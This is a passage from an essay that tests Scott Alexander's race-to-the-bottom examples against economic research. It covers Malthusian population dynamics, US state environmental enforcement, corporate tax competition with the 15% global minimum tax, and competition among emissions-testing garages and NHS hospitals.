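How hard the trap pulled is in dispute. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling people's real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. A plague's effect on wages would therefore take 116 years to fade by half, or 354 years if people worked the same number of days throughout. With a pull that weak, modest progress can keep people well above subsistence for centuries. In their model, the long-run wage, as a logarithm, is

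*w* = μ ÷ (αγ) + a constant

where μ is productivity growth per decade and γ now measures how strongly population growth responds to income. With α at 0.49 and γ at 0.09, growth of 3% a decade adds 0.68, which doubles the wage. Growth of 6% quadruples it. Bouscasse and colleagues think this could account for golden ages such as those of ancient Rome and Song China.

Madsen, Robertson and Ye report in VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously* that when incomes in 17 European countries between 900 and 1870 moved away from their usual level, the gap closed by 2% to 3% a year. At that rate, it would halve in roughly 23 to 35 years. Errors in the data may account for some of that speed. If a historian overestimates income in one period and estimates the next correctly, income will seem to have dropped back.

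Births responded to wages too. Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf (2017), in *Malthus in the Bedroom*, studied 62,223 births to 15,845 English families between 1540 and 1850. When real wages were one standard deviation higher (a typical swing), couples conceived their next child about 10% faster. Cinnirella and colleagues think poorer couples deliberately spaced out their children. Clark and Cummins reply in *Randomness in the Bedroom* (2019) that badly fed women may have conceived less easily, which would also fit Malthus's mechanism.

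In *The Malthusian Trap Never Existed*, Guthmann makes a more radical challenge. He uses the share of Europeans living in towns to argue that the continent had long stretches of both progress and decline over three thousand years. DeLong (2026), an economist at Berkeley, points out that this argument relies on guesses about how many people lived in towns of 5,000 or more, and on the assumption that this share is a good guide to living standards. Ashraf and Galor reject that assumption, because better technology may make countries denser and more urban without making their people richer. Bouscasse and colleagues would also expect long rises and falls if the trap were weak.

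The wage estimates are still changing. King's College London's *Global study reshapes understanding of historic wage gaps between nations* (2026) describes research that accounts for the extra money people in cold places had to spend on heating, clothing and light. With this adjustment, London and Amsterdam look considerably poorer from the thirteenth century on, and some of Europe's apparent early lead disappears.

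### Leisure, art and farming

Nobody has a data set on pre-industrial art, but England's wage records give some evidence about leisure. Between 1270 and 1440, daily wages rose by 161%, while yearly income, which also depends on the number of days worked, rose by only 70%. This implies that people worked about a third fewer days and took much of the gain as free time. By the early seventeenth century they were working as much as before the plague, and afterwards they worked far more, which loosely resembles the thought experiment in which rats give up art. However, other researchers find much smaller changes in working days, and longer hours spread too quickly to be explained simply by hard-working families having more children than the rest.

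Birth records suggest that selection, if anything, favoured people with more leisure. In the families that Cinnirella and colleagues studied, the wives of gentlemen and merchants conceived their next child about 19% faster than the wives of labourers. Selection also depended on how many children survived, which birth gaps don't measure.

People in poor farming societies also sang, danced, carved and built temples for thousands of years. If art only used up resources, and competition were as fierce as on the island, art should have vanished. Perhaps selection was too weak to remove it, or perhaps art helped groups hold together enough to make up for the resources it used. Monks and nuns fit the argument even less well. They have had almost no children for well over a thousand years, but their orders survive by recruiting from other families.

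Farming fits Alexander's argument better. In *Week 2*, an economic history course outline, DeLong (2026) writes that people who gave up hunting and gathering for wheat, rice and maize became "shorter, sicker, and more unequal". He describes 10,000 foragers growing into 200 million farmers. People took up farming independently in several parts of the world, and it spread to most of the land that could support it, so the feared outcome happened nearly everywhere it could have.

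Farming's advantage was that it supported more people. Ashraf and Galor estimate that a country that took up farming about 500 years earlier than another had half a person more per square kilometre in 1500, when the average was six. Going back to foraging would have been difficult even for people who understood what they had lost, because it could not feed the larger population.

Ricón blames the farmers' poor health on ignorance of nutrition and on war. He says that, from a god's-eye view, the best outcome would have been for farmers to eat a balanced diet and not fight, rather than for everyone to remain a hunter-gatherer. That may be right, but Alexander's argument requires only that farmers outnumbered foragers, regardless of what either group knew. It is harder to say whether the switch to farming was a loss overall. Ricón notes that utilitarians, who add up everyone's happiness, may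 prefer a crowded island to a comfortable one.

### How people got out

Both of Malthus's conditions failed. Land became less important first. Before coal, people got most of their energy from land, as firewood and fodder for horses. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α, the importance of land, fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860, so each extra worker pulled wages down by less.

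England's population grew by more than 1% a year in this period, and wages kept up. The historian Tony Wrigley observes, in a passage discussed in *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*, that growth that fast would have meant falling wages and hunger in any earlier age. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era* dates the change in Germany to the 1810s. Emigration to the Americas also helped, as what Blanc and Wacziarg call an "escape valve" for Europe's high birth rates (summarised in Lewis 2025, *Growth Transitions*).

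From the late nineteenth century, the link between income and births reversed, and richer people began to have fewer children, perhaps because education had become more valuable and parents preferred to spend more on each child. In 2024, the United Nations put the world average at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, with more than half of all countries below the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. It expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. According to the Hoover Institution, most people in the early nineteenth century lived in extreme poverty by today's standards, and fewer than 10% do now.

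### Large families

One reply is that the escape can only be temporary, because people who still want many children will eventually outnumber everyone else. Alexander discusses Quiverfull, a Christian movement that encourages very large families. Its members have calculated that if they begin as 2% of the population and have eight children per couple while everyone else has two, they will make up half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that all the children stay in the movement.

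Alexander quotes the Quiverfull movement's own article as saying that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults, although its writers expected their own children to do better. If 80% of Quiverfull's children left, only 1.6 of each couple's eight would stay, and the movement would shrink by a fifth every generation unless it won converts. To grow without converts, a group has to keep more than two children per couple. That means more than a quarter of them if couples have eight, and more than two thirds if they have three.

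Some groups easily meet this condition. Amish couples in North America have about six children, and about 85% of those children join the church as adults. The Amish population is now about 400,000 and doubles roughly every twenty years. At that rate it would reach 170 million, half the present population of the United States, in about 175 years.

That forecast assumes nothing changes for eight or nine doublings, and high birth rates do not always last. The Hutterites, another communal Christian group, averaged around ten children per woman in the middle of the twentieth century and now have far fewer. Still, the argument needs only one group that keeps both its high birth rate and its members, so low birth rates today do not refute it. On Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson goes further and predicts that competition will eventually produce descendants who value reproduction for its own sake.

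Even if the Amish became most of the country's population, they would not closely resemble Alexander's rats. They have kept their hymns, their quilts and plenty of time with their neighbours, and that way of life is part of how they keep their children in the community.

### Frozen lakes

Malthus seems to have been broadly right about most of the past few thousand years, though the trap was weaker and slower than he thought. This long record tells us little about competition now, because the societies that Ashraf and Galor compared all depended on land, and in all of them prosperity probably brought more children. Checking northern lakes every January would not show whether they are frozen in July. Likewise, adding more such societies or more centuries makes the conclusion firmer for places like them, but does not extend it to places where either condition has gone.

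Anyone applying the Malthusian record to a modern contest therefore has to show that there, too, winners multiply and all draw on something that cannot grow with them. Alexander's forecast about copied minds would meet both conditions. If a copy earned more than it cost to run, somebody would make another, until there was no spare hardware and each copy earned only enough to cover its running costs. The old trap took so long to close partly because people need decades to raise a child, and copying a mind would take far less time.

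## Governments competing on environmental rules and corporate tax

The tenth example on Alexander's list is governments that lure business by lowering taxes and relaxing rules. This trap has to work through governments' choices, since governments don't multiply as Malthus's farmers did. A state relaxes its pollution limits to win a factory from its neighbour, the neighbour relaxes its own to win it back, and both end up with dirtier air and about as many factories as before. The law professor Richard Revesz, in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997), describes this supposed race as a prisoner's dilemma, though he doubts that competition between states usually works that way.

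American states are a good place to look for a race to the bottom, because they all enforce the same federal pollution laws. The federal government sets minimum standards, and a state may run the programme itself if its own rules are at least as strict. Konisky (2007) reports in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* that state agencies carried out 96% of the inspections and 88% of the punitive actions under the Clean Water Act in 2003. A state that wants to please a factory owner can't easily go below the federal standard, but it can send fewer inspectors.

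### How to detect a race

Enforcement might fall in every state at once because of a recession or a new president, so a downward trend would not prove that states were competing. Researchers look instead at whether each state responds to its competitors. Konisky gives the standard equation:

*E*ᵢₜ = δ Σⱼ ωᵢⱼₜ*E*ⱼₜ + β*X*ᵢₜ + *s*ᵢ + *y*ₜ + εᵢₜ

*E*ᵢₜ is how strictly state *i* enforces the law in year *t*, for instance the number of inspections per regulated facility. The sum is the average enforcement of the state's competitors, weighted by ω, and δ measures how strongly the state follows that average. *X* covers the state's circumstances, such as its unemployment rate and the governor's party. *s* accounts for lasting differences between states, *y* accounts for things that affect every state in a given year, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

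Konisky treats the other states in the same economic region as competitors and weights them by population. Suppose a state has two competitors, one with 10 million people and 40 inspections per 100 facilities, and one with 5 million people and 70 inspections. Their weighted average is 50. If δ is 0.5 and the average drops to 40, the state will carry out five fewer inspections per 100 facilities.

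Because the states influence one another's enforcement at the same time, an ordinary regression would give a biased δ. Konisky therefore predicts the competitors' enforcement from their income, population, density and urbanisation, and uses the predictions in place of the real figures. This works only if, for example, Indiana's income affects Ohio's enforcement solely through Indiana's enforcement. That may not hold, because a boom in Indiana may also bring orders to Ohio's factories.

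A positive δ shows that states follow one another, but they might be following one another upwards. A race to the bottom predicts an asymmetric response, in which a government loosens its rules when rivals are laxer but does not tighten them when rivals are stricter. To look for it, researchers estimate two slopes. If *R* is the competitors' average, the equation becomes

*E*ᵢₜ = δ₀*I*ᵢₜ*R*ᵢₜ + δ₁(1 − *I*ᵢₜ)*R*ᵢₜ + the other terms as before

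where *I* is 1 if the state has been stricter than its competitors and 0 if it has been laxer. In a race to the bottom, δ₀ is positive and δ₁ is zero.

The asymmetry makes temporary cuts permanent. Suppose that two states each inspect 100 plants a year, and that a state stricter than its rival closes half the gap every year while a laxer one does nothing. A budget crisis cuts the second state to 80 inspections for one year. The first state drops to 90 the next year, just as the second returns to 100. The second state is now stricter, so it falls to 95, then 92.5, and eventually to 90. After one bad year in one state, both permanently do ten fewer inspections a year. If the laxer state also closed half the gap each year, they would have met at 95, and a one-year increase of 20 inspections in one state would have brought both back to 100.

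### The American evidence changed direction

Engel (1997), in *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, surveyed state environmental regulators and reviewed studies of where firms choose to build. She concluded that many states relax their standards to attract or keep industry but seldom gain from it, because environmental standards have little influence on where firms go. If she was right, the states were doing worse than the players in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who defects alone gains.

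Some later research found that polluting investment does move towards laxer places, so the states may have been less mistaken than they seemed. Almost half of the senior state officials Konisky surveyed thought enforcement was an important factor in where firms put new facilities. His later article, *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, adds that decisions in competing states influence their agencies. An official who wrongly thinks strict inspections drive factories away may still cut inspections, but survey answers don't show what the officials actually did.

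In one of the first studies of how states behaved, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) examined what manufacturers in each state spent on controlling pollution. They found that states reacted to neighbours within two years and to more distant states within five. States reacted to those that had started out stricter and ignored the laxer ones, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. A year later, Levinson confirmed the basic finding and found no convincing evidence that competition had intensified in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave states more authority.

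*Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods 2006) found the opposite in surface mining. States adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors' but did not react significantly when it was laxer. Coal can't move, but a company with deposits in several states can choose where to dig next. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007) studied state enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000. It found clear evidence that states responded to one another, but not the asymmetry seen in surface mining.

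Konisky suspected that an average over all states might hide a race to the bottom among the vulnerable ones. His dissertation, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, had already found that some states weakened enforcement in response to competition while others strengthened it. He then tested whether states responded more to their competitors if they had small, slow-growing or pollution-heavy economies, or industries that could easily relocate. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and only modestly. In several tests, the only states that responded were those that should have felt the least pressure.

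People who doubted the race to the bottom welcomed these results. The political science blog Good Authority cited Konisky's article to argue against the fear that giving power to the states would weaken environmental rules. Ricón's judgement that the evidence mostly goes against Alexander dates from 2015, so it also rests on this older research.

By contrast, more recent work has found evidence that states compete over environmental rules. Many states have passed "no more stringent" laws, which forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. These laws make the federal minimum, which was meant to stop states from setting standards too low, a maximum as well. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, Woods (2021) used differences in when states adopted these laws, and how broad they were, to study why they spread. He found that competition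 drove their spread, with states copying their immediate neighbours' policies and also responding to costs in a wider group of states with similar economies.

After reaching opposite conclusions, Konisky and Woods worked together on a longer record in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*. They examined 35 years of state enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules and found robust evidence of the asymmetric response in both. In mining, the response was stronger under Republican presidents.

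| Study | What it measured | Which rivals states followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fredriksson and Millimet | Cost of controlling pollution | Stricter ones |
| Woods (2006) | Surface mining enforcement | Laxer ones |
| Konisky (2007) | Air, water and waste enforcement, 1985–2000 | Both |
| Konisky and Woods | Mining and air enforcement over 35 years | Laxer ones |

The air result is the important change, because Konisky had looked for the asymmetry there before and not found it. The new record is more than twice as long, which makes a difference between two slopes easier to detect, and states may also have begun to compete harder after 2000. Longer records for water and hazardous waste might not show the same result.

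Even a robust asymmetry can be small. If δ₀ were 0.05, a state would cut half an inspection in response to a drop of ten among its rivals. The studies also can't show how strict states would have been if they had never competed. On present evidence, competition lowers American enforcement in at least two programmes, and federal law limits how far enforcement can fall.

### Seventeen standards in 24 countries

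Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, recorded every change to 17 environmental limits in 24 countries between 1970 and 2005. The countries were European except for the United States, Mexico and Japan. Of the 918 changes, 865 made a limit stricter and 53 made it looser, although independent countries' rules might be expected to fall further because they have no federal government above them.

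This is much closer to a fair count than Alexander's list, because the researchers chose policies that were easy to measure and then recorded changes in both directions. They counted the introduction of a new limit as a tightening, which biases the count toward tightening because a country with no limit cannot loosen one. But 17 limits in 24 countries allow at most 408 first introductions, so in at least 457 cases a country tightened a limit it already had, compared with 53 in which a country loosened one.

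Many of the 53 were not really concessions to industry. Sixteen came from a change in how European countries measured nitrogen oxides from cars. Most of the increases in industrial discharge limits came from Mexico and eastern European countries, which had extremely strict limits that they did not apply and replaced them with realistic ones in the 1990s.

The 17 limits fall into three groups: product standards, which govern what firms may sell; process standards, which govern how they make it; and a few rules that have no bearing on trade.

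| Type of standard | Example | Changes | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (6) | Lead in petrol | 569 | 97% | 3% |
| Process (8) | Sulphur from power plants | 253 | 91% | 9% |
| No bearing on trade (3) | Recycling targets | 96 | 90% | 10% |

Competition should weaken process standards the most, because a factory can escape them by moving abroad and still sell its goods at home. But countries loosened these standards about as often as they loosened rules that don't affect trade at all. If foreign competition had been forcing governments to give way, they should have loosened process standards much more often than the other rules.

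Alexander's example leaves out a reason product standards rose. Carmakers find it expensive to design and license a different car for every market, so once California tightened its emission limits, most American states quickly followed. Firms that have to meet a strict standard in one market may prefer the same standard everywhere.

Holzinger and Sommerer attribute much of the rise to cooperation between governments. EU members tightened their limits more often than other countries, as did countries that had joined more international environmental agreements, while openness to trade made no detectable difference. They compare a common European standard to a cartel that nobody can cheat on, because it spares firms and governments the competition they fear. In Alexander's terms, this is coordination, though a few dozen governments arranged it among themselves without a ruler to impose it.

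Cooperation can't explain all of the tightening, because the EU had not harmonised the five limits on industrial discharges into water, yet 110 of the 133 changes to them made them stricter. Voters who care about clean rivers are probably part of the explanation. The count also covers only changes in the law, whereas the American studies measured how strictly officials enforced it. The eastern European limits show that law and enforcement can differ widely, so the European record does not rule out the kind of race that Konisky and Woods found. Standards might also have risen faster without competition.

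Competing officials can also respond to a change in their own incentives. Chinese cities used to sell industrial land cheaply to attract investment, when their leaders' careers depended mainly on economic growth. In *Bureaucratic Incentives and Environmental Competition*, Fan, Shen and Hui analysed more than 250,000 land sales in 279 cities. They found that officials became less inclined to discount the land once the central government also judged them on the environment, even though it had not banned the discounts.

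### Looser rules as a sensible choice

Revesz disputes the assumption so far that loosening a rule is a loss. A state in effect sells firms the right to locate there, and the price includes taxes and the cost of complying with its rules. We usually welcome competition that lowers the price of ordinary goods, so he thinks anyone who calls such competition between states ruinous should explain the difference. A poor district may reasonably accept more smoke than a rich one in return for better wages. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, usefully distinguishes a race that leads to laxer rules from one that leads to undesirable results.

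Revesz relies on a model that the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab published in 1988. In the model, many small jurisdictions compete for mobile capital, while workers stay put. Extra capital raises wages but also brings pollution. Each jurisdiction sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution, and its residents bear all the pollution it allows.

| Factory | Extra wages | Damage from pollution |
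|---|---|---|
| 1st | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 2nd | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| 3rd | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| 4th | $40,000 | $70,000 |

The town should admit three factories, and it will if their taxes cover only the services it provides them, such as police and fire protection. Oates and Schwab showed that competition pushes taxes to exactly that level. The towns in their model therefore end up with the right amount of pollution, although each is only trying to please its own residents.

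The result depends on that tax. If each factory pays $35,000 more in tax than its services cost, the fourth is worth $75,000 to the town, so the town will accept $70,000 of damage to get it. But the $35,000 would otherwise have gone to some other town, so the country loses $30,000. Conversely, a town that subsidises every factory by $15,000 will turn away the third, although that factory would do more good than harm.

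Revesz concludes that competition may produce rules that are too strict as easily as rules that are too lax. Oates himself was more cautious. In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) points out that the model assumes governments that are too small to affect the national capital market, do not act strategically toward their neighbours, and have every tax they need. A government that can tax only mobile capital tends to provide too few public services and set standards that are too lax. Engel also called the model's assumptions highly unrealistic, and later evidence supports her on one of them, because American states plainly do take their neighbours into account. That doesn't prove that the resulting standards are too low, which would require estimates of damage and wages in each state.

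Revesz also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the model. If the federal government forces every state to adopt strict pollution rules, a state that had attracted firms with lax ones can weaken its worker safety rules instead. If the federal government regulates those too, states can compete on consumer protection, and then on tax. He meant this as a case against federal rules, which he thought would only move the harm elsewhere. A pessimist could use the same argument to claim that one agreement will not end a race.

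### How far corporate tax rates fell

Tax is the better case for Alexander. Holzinger and Sommerer, who found no race to the bottom in environmental rules, cite several earlier studies that found competition drives down taxes on capital, as theory predicts. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, reports that the world's average corporate tax rate fell from 40.2% in 1980 to 23.6% in 2025, with a decline in every region. Some of the change reflects a different mix of countries in the average. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026) gives an average rate of 28.0% for 2000, 21.5% for 2019 and 21.2% for both 2020 and 2026. Nearly all of the fall since 2000 had happened by 2019, and the average has since stopped falling.

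Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008) estimated how closely governments follow one another's corporate tax rates, using data on 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999. When the average rate in the other countries fell by one percentage point, a government cut its own by about 0.7 points. They found this only among countries that let capital move freely, which suggests that governments were competing for investment and not just following a trend.

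An estimate of 0.7 helps explain why rates could fall so far without reaching zero. Suppose every government has its own reason to cut its rate by one point. Each then responds to the others' cuts with a further 0.7 points, then 0.49, then 0.34, and so on. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points, more than three times the original cut. The successive cuts shrink towards zero, as increases in arms spending do in Richardson's model when each country's reaction to its rival is weaker than its reluctance to spend. If governments matched one another's cuts point for point, this calculation would put no limit on the fall.

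### Why rates did not reach zero

A large country has more to lose from a low corporate tax rate. Suppose that cutting the rate from 25% to 10% would attract $50 billion of foreign profits. In a small country where firms already earn $10 billion, revenue would rise from $2.5 billion to $6 billion. In a large one where they earn $1,000 billion, revenue would fall from $250 billion to $105 billion. Actual rates fit this pattern well. Nearly all of the 15 places that had no general corporate tax in 2025 were small islands, while the G7 countries had an average rate of 28.6%. But large countries have also cut their rates, as the United States did in 2017.

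Much of the remaining corporate tax may pay for services that firms use. Even in Oates and Schwab's model, where competition is as strong as possible, the tax doesn't fall below the cost of the services that firms receive. Politics also slows the fall in taxes. Konisky cites research by Basinger and Hallerberg on the costs that weaken tax competition, which come from interest groups that oppose tax cuts and political institutions that make change difficult. Having no corporate tax would also give a country's best-paid workers a reason to turn themselves into companies.

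Alexander lists tax revenue among the things governments lose, but the evidence contradicts this. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) reports that corporate tax rose from 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023, when it averaged 3.5% of GDP across 135 jurisdictions. In low-income countries, it grew from 0.8% to 3.1% of GDP over the same period. The Tax Foundation explains that governments generally made up for lower rates by removing tax reliefs, so firms paid the lower rate on more of their profits.

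Revenue might have grown even more at the old rates. If the average rate had stayed at 28% and firms had reported the same profits, revenue would have been about 4.6% of GDP instead of 3.5%. This overstates the loss, because at the higher rate firms would have invested less or moved more of their profits to tax havens. Even so, competition may have cost governments a good deal of money while their revenue was rising.

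Corporate tax rates also still vary widely between countries, which the averages don't show. Of the 145 jurisdictions that the OECD covered in 2025, 26 had rates of at least 30%, and 11 had a rate of zero or no corporate tax. The Tax Foundation counted eight countries that raised their rates that year and five that cut them. According to Morocco World News, only four raised their rates between 2025 and 2026, and two of those, Morocco and Lithuania, had also done so the year before. Morocco's rate of 35% is now among the world's highest. These recent changes do not look like a race to the bottom, although the long fall in rates before them did.

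### A floor of 15%

In 2021, more than 140 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose such a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. The country collects €5 million, and the group's home country may collect the missing €10 million. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the group operates may. The low-tax country has then given up €10 million without becoming any more attractive to the group, so it does better to collect that money itself, and the rules give it the first right to do so.

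The voluntary pact in Alexander's lake example failed because Mike earned more by refusing to sign. The 15% global minimum tax addresses this problem. A tax haven gains little by staying out of the agreement, because other countries collect the tax instead. By 2025, 15 of the 33 jurisdictions with no corporate tax or a rate below 15% had adopted a domestic top-up tax, including Bermuda, Hungary and the United Arab Emirates.

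The scheme has since spread further, but it has a large gap. In January 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the rules that let other countries collect the missing tax, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum tax. Countries' domestic top-up taxes still apply to those groups. Saudi Arabia will introduce a top-up tax in January 2027, as Ata (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*. Ireland, which long attracted multinationals with a 12.5% rate, expects the higher rate to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

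Collecting the tax is harder than passing the law. Indonesia's tax office has identified 22,662 taxpayers who appear to fall under the minimum tax, but only a quarter have complied, CNN Indonesia reported in *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global* (2026).

Regfollower (2024) reports the OECD's view that governments' expectation of the minimum tax may have helped to stop the fall in rates before the tax took effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average rate had almost stopped falling by 2020, a year before the agreement. The minimum tax also doesn't apply to every firm. Large multinationals pay about 45% of corporate tax in the countries that report such figures, and most of the firms that pay the rest are too small for the rule.

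Governments are also finding other ways to compete, much as Revesz predicted. The Tax Foundation notes that countries are considering refundable tax credits, which the minimum tax rules permit and which can pay a firm more than it owes in tax. These credits can attract factories while the official rate stays at 15%, so a researcher who tracked only tax rates would miss this competition.

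## Competition between firms and in experiments

If Alexander's principle holds anywhere, it should hold in business, because a firm that keeps losing customers closes, while a government that loses a factory to its neighbour keeps governing. His example is a sweatshop owner in a cutthroat industry who would like to pay his workers more. If he did, he would have to raise his prices, and cheaper rivals would bankrupt him.

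### How much room a seller has

Alexander's story holds exactly under perfect competition, where sellers of identical goods undercut one another until the price only covers costs. If shirts sell for $5 and each costs $4 in materials and $1 in wages, an owner who raises wages by a fifth spends $5.20 on a shirt. He sells nothing at that price, and he loses 20 cents on every shirt he sells at $5.

Mowshowitz thinks few real markets are perfectly competitive, and his post *Perfect Competition* cites the survival of so much value as evidence. His follow-up, *Imperfect Competition* (2019), examines what prevents perfect competition in several markets. Near him, the same packet of butter cost $3.19 at one supermarket, $3.79 at another one a block away and about $4.49 at a third. Under perfect competition, the third shop would sell no butter. It sells some because people choose a supermarket by distance,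 buy many things in one trip and don't know what each item costs elsewhere. Shops exploit this by selling a few goods cheaply to draw people in and overcharging for others.

Sellers at a farmers' market have even more room to pursue goals other than profit. Their cider varies from batch to batch, customers pay extra to support someone they know, and a farmer who loves plum tomatoes can grow them even if another crop would earn more.

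Brendan Long, a commenter, objected that most of these imperfections just let sellers overcharge. He also thought Alexander had misread the sweatshop example, because if workers could easily move to a better job, the owner would have to pay them more, however many rivals he had. Mowshowitz replied that inefficiency usually hurts buyers, but that it protects some things an efficient market would eliminate. He makes exceptions for ride-hailing apps and, at times, airlines, which he thinks have been worse than perfectly competitive because firms spent heavily to enter and could not easily leave.

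The weakness in his argument is that a standard can fall even in an imperfect market. Suppose the shirt maker has loyal customers, so he sells 1,000 shirts a month at $6, makes $1 on each and can afford to raise wages. Then a rival cuts wages by 20 cents a shirt, lowers its price by the same amount and takes 300 of those sales. If he keeps wages the same, his profit falls from $1,000 to $700. He survives, so nothing forces him to match the cuts. But if he matches them and wins the sales back, he earns $1,000 again. He will probably do so unless he is willing to give up $300 a month to protect his workers' pay.

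On Nintil, Ricón doubts that many owners agonise over this. He says sweatshop owners don't seem to care much about their workers, so low pay reflects what the owners want and there is no coordination problem. He adds that sweatshops pay better than the alternatives open to their workers. One way to tell the two accounts apart would be to ask owners about a law that made them and all their rivals pay more. An owner who wanted to raise pay but was held back by competition would welcome the law, while an indifferent owner would have little reason to.

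### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State requires emissions tests for cars. Private garages do the testing at prices the state sets (about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere), so they can't compete on price but can attract customers by being lenient. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, or connect the testing equipment to a cleaner car of the same model.

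Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 and found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. The lost business matters far more to a garage than the fee does. Owners returned after 42% of tests, so the drop is nearly 5 percentage points. If a car needs $2,200 of service and repairs a year, half of it profit before overheads, and a returning owner would have all the work done at the garage, a failed test would cost the garage about $50 in the following year.

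Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the neighbourhood and for the car's make, model, age and mileage. About 7,000 in every 100,000 cars fail, and one more rival turns 70 to 90 of those failures into passes. Leniency rose with each rival up to about the sixth. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most likely to become lenient when they had rivals nearby.

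Garages that are close together might be teaching each other how to cheat rather than competing. Bennett and colleagues checked this by looking at 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities. These garages had no customers to lose, and they were not more lenient when other garages were nearby. Rivals also made little difference to results for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

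This is good evidence that a standard can fall in a market that is far from perfectly competitive. The average garage had 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles, and 46% had none. But the effect is small. Six rivals would turn about 8% of failures into passes, whereas studies of an older kind of test estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed. Most cheating seems to happen whether or not a rival is nearby, perhaps because owners can drive a mile to a lenient garage. Punishment was also rare. In 2010 the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, a total equal to about 1.5% of the number of garages in the study.

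Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared cars' emissions on the road with the legal limits and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. But firms can also lower standards by cooperating. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, which left more luggage space and put more nitrogen oxides in the air.

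### Hospitals at fixed prices

In 2006 England's National Health Service (NHS) started making its hospitals compete. Family doctors had to offer each patient a choice of five hospitals, and the government published information about quality and waiting times. It also fixed the price of each treatment, so a hospital could win patients only by being better or more convenient.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, found that this competition saved lives without raising costs. According to their 2011 working paper, they compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The reform applied everywhere at once, so they had no unaffected hospitals for comparison. But it could create real competition only where patients had several hospitals within reach. If death rates fell more in those places than in areas with only one hospital, competition probably helped. Better drugs,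 or anything else that lowered deaths everywhere, would not affect the comparison.

They measured competition by squaring each hospital's share of a neighbourhood's patients and adding up the squares. The index is 1 if everyone goes to one hospital, and 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, if four hospitals each treat a quarter. An excellent hospital that attracted patients from all its neighbouring hospitals would look like a monopoly on this index, so they used shares predicted from distance and other characteristics that do not depend on quality.

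Before the reform, heart attack patients were more likely to die in areas with more competition, and afterwards they were less likely to. Ambulances take these patients to the nearest hospital, so hospitals could not improve their death rates by turning away the sickest. The patients did not choose their hospital either, so the improvement must have come from hospitals getting better generally as they tried to attract other patients. But something else that helped city hospitals between 2003 and 2007 could have produced part of it, and only 45% of patients remembered being offered a choice.

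Most American studies of hospitals with fixed prices agree, but one found more deaths among heart attack and pneumonia patients in the more competitive parts of the Los Angeles area, and another found no effect on deaths. When hospitals set their own prices, economic theory makes no general prediction about quality, and the evidence is mixed.

### What the customer wants and can see

Prices were fixed in both New York and England, but competition moved standards in opposite directions because car owners wanted to pass, while patients wanted to live. Competition gives customers more of what they want, to the extent that they can tell whether they are getting it. The other studies that Bennett and colleagues and Gaynor and colleagues cite mostly fit this pattern.

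| Who competed | Who chose between them | What the choosers wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions testers | Car owners | A pass | More dirty cars passed |
| Bond-rating agencies | Firms selling the bonds | A high rating | Ratings rose when a third agency entered |
| Liver transplant centres | Patients | A high place on the waiting list | Centres exaggerated how ill patients were |
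| English hospitals in the 1990s | Local health authorities | Low prices and short waits | Quality fell |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients and their doctors | Good care | Fewer patients died |

The transplant centres come closest to Alexander's principle. They admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the list. Because rival centres did the same, the livers went to much the same patients as they would have if every centre had been honest.

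Customers want good care in both hospital rows. But in the 1990s, the health authorities negotiated over price and had very little information about quality, so a hospital gained little by improving it. The 2006 reform changed prices, choice and information together, so the study cannot show which mattered most.

On this account, competition can protect a sweatshop's wages better than its safety. Shoppers see the price of a shirt but not the wage behind it, so they do little to protect wages or safety. Workers can see the wage, and competition pushes it up if other employers want them, but they often can't see that a building is unsafe. Ricón, who defends sweatshops on pay, accepts that owners should have to tell workers about such risks.

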